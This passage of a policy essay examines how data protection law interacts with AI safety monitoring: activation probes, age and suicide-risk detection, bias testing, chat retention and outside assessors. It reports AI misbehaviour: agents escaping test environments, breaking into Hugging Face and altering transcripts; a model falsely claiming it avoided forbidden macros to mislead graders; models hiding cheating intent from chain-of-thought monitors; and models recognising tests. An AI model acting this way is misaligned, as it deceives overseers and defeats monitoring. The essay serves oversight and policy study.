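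A probe score would be much less persuasive in court than evidence from the model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that, with dangerous AI systems, even results from a well-supported method for reading a model's internals would probably not convince people to take strong action unless they led to behavioural evidence.

Output tests miss effects on questions that nobody thought to ask. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* points out that they also can't detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. And a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test.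 But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded its activations, the descriptions referred to a scenario constructed to manipulate it. This is probably a smaller problem for discrimination tests, because questions about salaries look much more like ordinary use.

The missed estimates may matter less for data protection than for safety. An estimate of Mehmet's religion does him little harm if it changes none of the answers he gets and nobody stores it. An authority could therefore examine outputs first and ask for activations only when it needs to explain a difference in them.

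Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. When Anthropic's researchers examined decoded activations, these suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A person's first language can suggest their ethnic origin, so the researchers found the fault by reading the kind of estimate that a rule about representations might forbid.

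### Age and suicide risk

A tool that infers traits from a real person's chat evaluates that person automatically. Using it is therefore probably profiling under the GDPR, even if the provider only wants to protect the user, so the provider needs a legal basis.

Age is the easier case. It is not special category data, so legitimate interest may be enough. Italy's data protection authority required OpenAI to introduce age checks, and a provider has to know something about users' ages to apply special rules for children. But the law does not clearly require providers to estimate age. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but doesn't oblige them to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor.

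When most users are adults, age estimates also wrongly flag many of them as children. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and a tool flags 90% of them and 10% of adults. It would flag 45 children and 95 adults, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be adults. If the provider asked them all for identity documents, it would collect information much more sensitive than the original estimate. It could reduce the harm by giving flagged users a more cautious version of the chatbot and asking for proof of age only from those who object.

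Suicide risk is a harder case because information about it is health data. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts that users express. In the EU, a provider doing the same would need an Article 9 exception. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if that person is physically or legally unable to consent, and many people at risk are able to. A provider could ask for explicit consent when someone opens an account, but people who refused would lose the protection. The better solution is a specific law under the exception for substantial public interest, with limits on what the provider may store and whom it may tell.

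Such a law could cover statements like "I want to die" without covering every sign of low mood. A model that estimated suicide risk from someone's sleep and phrasing might identify more people in danger, but it would raise more false alarms and create health profiles of people who had said nothing about suicide. A ban on representing the risk at all would be much worse, because the model could not adapt its answers even to someone who asked for help.

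### Bias tests with sensitive data

To find out whether a chatbot treats Muslim users worse than others, a developer may need to know which users are Muslim. Neplenbroek and colleagues, for example, relied on users' self-reported traits to compare the advice that different groups received.

The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special category data to test for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, which would include the developer of a general chatbot. The bias must be likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The use of the data must also be strictly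 necessary, and the developer must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with advanced security
- control and document who has access
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing it
- delete it once the developer has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
- record why it needed the data

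These conditions would still allow some useful tests. A developer that wanted to train a probe on real chats could argue that synthetic chats produce unreliable probes. But it would first have to explain why it couldn't find the bias with invented accounts, and for a question such as salary advice, invented accounts would often be enough. The deletion rule also makes it harder to repeat a test on the next model.

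The permission in Article 4a covers detecting and correcting bias. An inspector who wanted to know only whether a model represented religion, not how it treated anyone, could hardly rely on it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the GDPR otherwise continues to apply, so a developer can't use the article as a general licence to study its users.

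Before the change, the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what was strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text largely follows that advice. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the reform made sensitive data easier to process without giving developers stronger duties. This is a fair criticism of the extension to ordinary systems, because Article 4a lets developers use disabled people's data to test those systems for bias but expressly creates no duty to do so.

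### Keeping chats for monitoring

Supervisors often have to work out what happened days or months after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways. The investigators could not query the main model involved.

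Those transcripts came from a benchmark, so data protection law was not much of an obstacle. An investigation into how a chatbot had treated suicidal users would need the users' own chats. The GDPR lets a provider keep identifiable data only as long as its purposes require, but sets no fixed time limit. Detecting abuse can be one of those purposes. For that purpose, a provider could more easily justify keeping all chats for a short period, and those that show signs of serious misuse for longer, than keeping everything in case it proves useful.

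In 2025, Anthropic's published policy set a retention limit of two years for chats that its safety systems had flagged and seven years for the scores from those systems. A high score for suicide risk may be more damaging than the ambiguous sentence it was based on, so keeping only the score may not protect privacy better. Without the sentence, nobody can check whether the score was right.

Providers rarely need to save activations for an investigation, because they can recompute close approximations from the chat and a copy of the model. Deleting saved activations therefore does little to protect users if the provider keeps their messages. Investigators need the exact version of the model as well as the messages, so an order to delete an unlawfully trained model could destroy evidence. A regulator could avoid this by having the developer keep a sealed copy for a limited time.

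### Outside assessors

Independent assessors can check a developer's claims about its own monitoring, but they complicate the question of who may see users' chats. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer, and reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The evaluators would check, for example, whether monitors cover everywhere the developer uses its models internally and would detect a model acting without permission.

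An assessor could see users' data while acting as the developer's processor, but it would then have to follow the developer's documented instructions, which fits badly with independence. An assessor that chose its own questions and methods would look more like a controller. The developer would then need a legal basis for sharing users' chats and would have to tell users about the recipients. After *SRB*, the developer would still have to tell them even if it removed names from the chats first.

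Article 4a may be a stricter barrier. It bars other parties from accessing the special category data that a developer uses to test for bias. It is unclear whether an assessor under contract is an "other party", but a cautious developer would probably not share the data. The assessor could still write the test, run it on the developer's machines and take away only the totals, but would then have to trust the developer's choice of chats and labels unless a regulator inspected a sample.

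Consent can help with ordinary chats. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their tool partly on conversations from users who had opted in to training. But people who opt in may not be typical, and chats about illness or crime may be much rarer among them.

### Monitors that read activations

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the easiest place to look for signs of bad behaviour, but it is becoming less informative as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

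Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops. Reading activations is one of the few methods that don't depend on what a model writes, so lawmakers should hesitate before restricting it.

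Much of what these monitors look for is information about the model, not about any person, such as its recognition that it is being tested or its unstated reasoning. For example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Researchers decoded its activations and found this described as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although none of that appeared in the output. A rule limited to personal data would still let developers look for such things.

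| What the monitor looks for | Is it about the user? | Is it special category data? | What would allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | No | Probably legitimate interest |
| Suicide risk | Yes | Yes | Explicit consent or a specific law |
| Worse treatment of Muslim users | Yes, if the test uses real users' religion | Yes, in that case | Article 4a, under strict conditions |
| Whether the model recognises a test | No | No | The same basis as for handling the chat, if monitoring is compatible with it |

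Monitoring the model is harder to separate from processing data about the user when the monitor runs on real chats, because it has to process the user's messages even if it outputs only a yes or no about the model. A probe for one property can reveal fairly little about the user, but a tool that writes free text may also describe them. For example, a description meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested could mention that the user is probably pregnant.

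Data protection law therefore favours narrow probes, while supervisors often want open-ended tools because they don't know in advance what will go wrong. A provider could have software check each description an open-ended tool produces, keep only the answer to the safety question and discard the rest. That would protect users reasonably well, but investigators could not search the discarded text later for something else. It would make sense to discard most descriptions from ordinary chats and keep full ones from test conversations with no real user.

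### Where data protection helps supervisors

The GDPR requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The controller must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. A developer that reads activations for signs of suicide risk would therefore probably have to document what the monitor detects, who sees the results and how long it keeps them.

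Safety supervisors need much of the same information. An authority can compare the documents with what the developer does and use its inspection powers if they don't match. Investigations can also inform the public. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI produced a detailed account of how the company handles corrections, blocks names and filters training data, which outsiders could not have learned from using ChatGPT.

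These duties have gaps, though. Companies don't generally have to publish impact assessments, and the duties apply only to personal data, so they may barely cover agents that work on a company's own code. An authority may also lack people who can judge whether a probe works. Cooperation with a safety institute would help, as long as the institute received only the personal data it needed.

### The incentive not to look

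A rule that penalised every forbidden representation a developer detected would give developers more reason not to look, because only a company that checked would have results for a regulator to demand. There seems to be no documented case of a developer abandoning a monitor for this reason. But the Hugging Face incident shows the danger of not running a monitor, though nothing suggests that privacy law was the cause. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

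Lawmakers could require providers to run standard tests, which would reduce the incentive not to examine what their models represent. They could also protect developers that report and fix problems. But a company might build a probe for religion in the name of safety and later use it for advertising. The protection should therefore cover only results that the company stores separately and uses for supervision, with penalties for any other use.

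A more serious danger is that developers would train models to pass the inspection. If the regulator's probe can detect a user's religion in a model's internal representations, the easiest response may be to keep training the model until the probe's score falls. That might remove the information, or it might leave it in a form the probe can't detect. The regulator could not tell which had happened from the score alone, and safety monitors that relied on similar readings might stop working too.

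The strongest evidence for this danger comes from written reasoning. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to monitor such reasoning fragile and advises developers to consider how their decisions affect it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same concern about decoded activations, which would become less useful for audits if developers rewarded models for producing harmless-looking ones.

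It is less clear how far this applies to activations. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* reports early results suggesting that methods for reading them can withstand such pressure. Those results concern deception, and a probe for religion might behave differently, because a model has many other clues to a user's religion. Until there is better evidence, a regulator that tests representations should keep some of its probes and test conversations secret and ask developers not to train against the rest. A rule about how providers use their estimates would avoid much of the problem, because a developer could comply by changing what its systems do with an estimate, without making the estimate harder to read.
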